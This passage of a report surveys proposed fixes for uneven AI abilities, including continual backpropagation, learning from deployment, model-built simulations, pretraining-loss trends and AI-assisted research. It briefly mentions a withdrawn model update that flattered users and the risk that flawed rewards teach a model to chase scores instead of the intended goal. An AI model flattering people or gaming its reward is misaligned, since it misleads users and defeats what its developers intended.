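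One rating a week carries at most one bit of information, but this scheme uses the rating only to decide whether to keep the lessons, which come from the session. A bigger problem is that people may approve of the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, and said that a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

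Javed doesn't think it's enough to pool data from many users, as Cursor does. He told Sequoia Capital that he would want to teach his own copy of the model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

Lambert doesn't want companies to offer continual learning to the public on the current path. He compares it to TikTok's feed, which can work out a person's interests within minutes, and thinks a far more capable system with access to private conversations would be dangerous if a company controlled it. He prefers models that look up past chats and corrections, or small models that learn on the user's device.

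### Networks that can go on learning

Sutton and Javed want to replace the training algorithm. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton argues that ordinary training eventually uses up a network's variety. A network starts with random weights, and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change, gradually turns them into useful features. This leaves less random material for learning later tasks. Continual backpropagation therefore keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training shows which of them are useful.

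He and his colleagues published the method, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a network on up to 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear classifier. With continual backpropagation, the network kept its ability to learn new tasks.

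That experiment measured how well a network learned the next task, not how well it remembered earlier ones. To help networks remember, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the network would have to learn along with the weights. Most weights would barely change after a new example, so old knowledge would survive, while a few would change quickly.

For this reason, Javed doesn't think a lab could switch an existing model to the new algorithms. It would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, and the model would learn how to learn during training. That is ambitious for a method whose best published results are on small networks. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well within the next couple of years.

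### Practice in a simulation the model builds

Patel also suggests that a model could get more practice out of limited real experience by writing its own reinforcement-learning environments, based on what it had seen at a user's workplace, and training in them. He calls this "dreaming". Unlike the notes that models already write to themselves, dreaming would change the weights. If it worked, labs would have another way to use compute to improve models. EfficientZero did something similar for Atari games, but Patel considers simulating the world much more speculative.

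Although Sutton calls synthetic data a big mistake, Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from simulators, as long as the agents build them themselves. An agent that had learned its own simulator could correct it after each wrong prediction, without waiting for an engineer to notice the error.

This would work better for some parts of a job than for others. A model that had watched someone use an accounting program for a week might rebuild the program well enough to practise on it. Predicting how the firm's finance director reacts to bad news would be much harder, and practising against a wrong prediction could make the model worse.

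### Better pretraining

Pretraining might help with several of these faults at once, because it covers thousands of subjects that nobody had to choose. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, written up by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The figures measure how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code, which they hadn't trained on.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of *L* means the model typically assigned that token a probability of $e^{-L}$.

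| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The Microsoft figure, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is directly comparable because Microsoft used the same test data and split the text into tokens the same way.

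Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

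The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the simplest explanation is a delayed catch-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI gives a similar account, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Mowshowitz reports that Ord has a different worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the test set is small. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, but a change that early is unlikely to explain a break in 2026.

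#### Would lower loss make abilities more even?

Better prediction of varied text could help even out a model's abilities. It probably raises the model's starting pass rate in many fields, including ones where nobody builds training environments, so later training would have more correct attempts to reinforce in all of them.

But OpenAI's figures come from code, which is already one of the models' strengths, and a lower loss on code doesn't show that a model has got better at reading clocks or judging arguments. Abilities become more even only if the weak ones improve faster than the strong ones. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after the break in the curve and still did far worse than people on questions about everyday images.

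Training after pretraining also matters a great deal. According to figures from Kaplan reported by ITHome, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from later training. If reinforcement learning produced much of the unevenness in those years, a better base model won't remove it unless the later training changes too.

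Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

Sutskever was more sceptical about scale. He told Patel in 2025 that pretraining would run out of data, and that he didn't think 100 times the scale would transform everything. OpenAI's mathematical results since then show that better pretraining could still produce large gains in at least one field.

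### Asking AI to find the missing method

AI might discover the right remedy if nobody knows it. Pachocki thinks this could happen as suddenly as the models' breakthroughs in mathematics. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but he points out that researchers have missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He presents this partly as a danger, because he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

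Earlier in 2026, AI agents were much less impressive at this kind of research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

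The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original. People don't find this easy either. Two of the main contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the test better reflects what models could do in the spring than at the end of the year.

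ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Lambert went further in 2025, arguing that better coding systems can optimise existing models but that only human ingenuity and open-ended research would produce continual learning. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to defend such a sharp distinction between what people and machines can do, though checking a new learning method takes far longer than checking a proof.

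### Agreement about the fault and about the repair

The best-known survey on the subject comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

Respondents widely agreed that something was missing, but the result doesn't show what they thought it was, because the answer depends on what counts as a current approach. Someone who believed self-distillation would solve the problem could have given the same answer as Sutton, who wants a different training algorithm. The survey also came before most of the progress in this report, and it may not reflect opinion at the labs, since many respondents work at universities.

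| Remedy | Supporters | Critics or main objection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied environments | Amodei | Sutskever, Reed | Some transfer between familiar fields |
| Mid-training | Common practice at labs | Needs suitable examples | Makes later reinforcement learning more effective |
| Value functions and step rewards | Sutskever | DeepSeek, in 2025 | Good estimates help, but are hard to get |
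| On-policy self-distillation | Patel | Weak after an early mistake | Promising in short tests |
| Learning from deployment | Patel, Sutton, Javed | Lambert, on social grounds | Works with data pooled from many users |
| Continual backpropagation | Sutton, Javed | Requires training from scratch | Works in small networks |
| Self-built simulations | Patel, Javed | The world is hard to simulate | Atari games |
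| Better pretraining | Pachocki | Sutskever, on scale alone | Lower loss, and new results in mathematics |
| AI researchers | Kokotajlo | Reed, Lambert | Faster research, still with human direction |

Of these remedies, mid-training comes closest to general support, and it is also among the least ambitious. Experts agree much less about continual learning. Patel and Javed both want models to learn from each user, but Patel suspects that labs mainly need a better training objective, which they could apply to their existing models, and doesn't see the architecture as the main obstacle. Javed sees a gap in the algorithms that no existing model can overcome. Lambert would expect either route to need an unpredictable breakthrough.

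The labs' optimists disagree with all three about whether the weights need to change at all. If models with long contexts and varied practice could match an employee after six months in the same job, continual learning would be convenient but not necessary. A lab can test that with its existing models, whereas testing Sutton and Javed's proposal at full scale would require a new training run.
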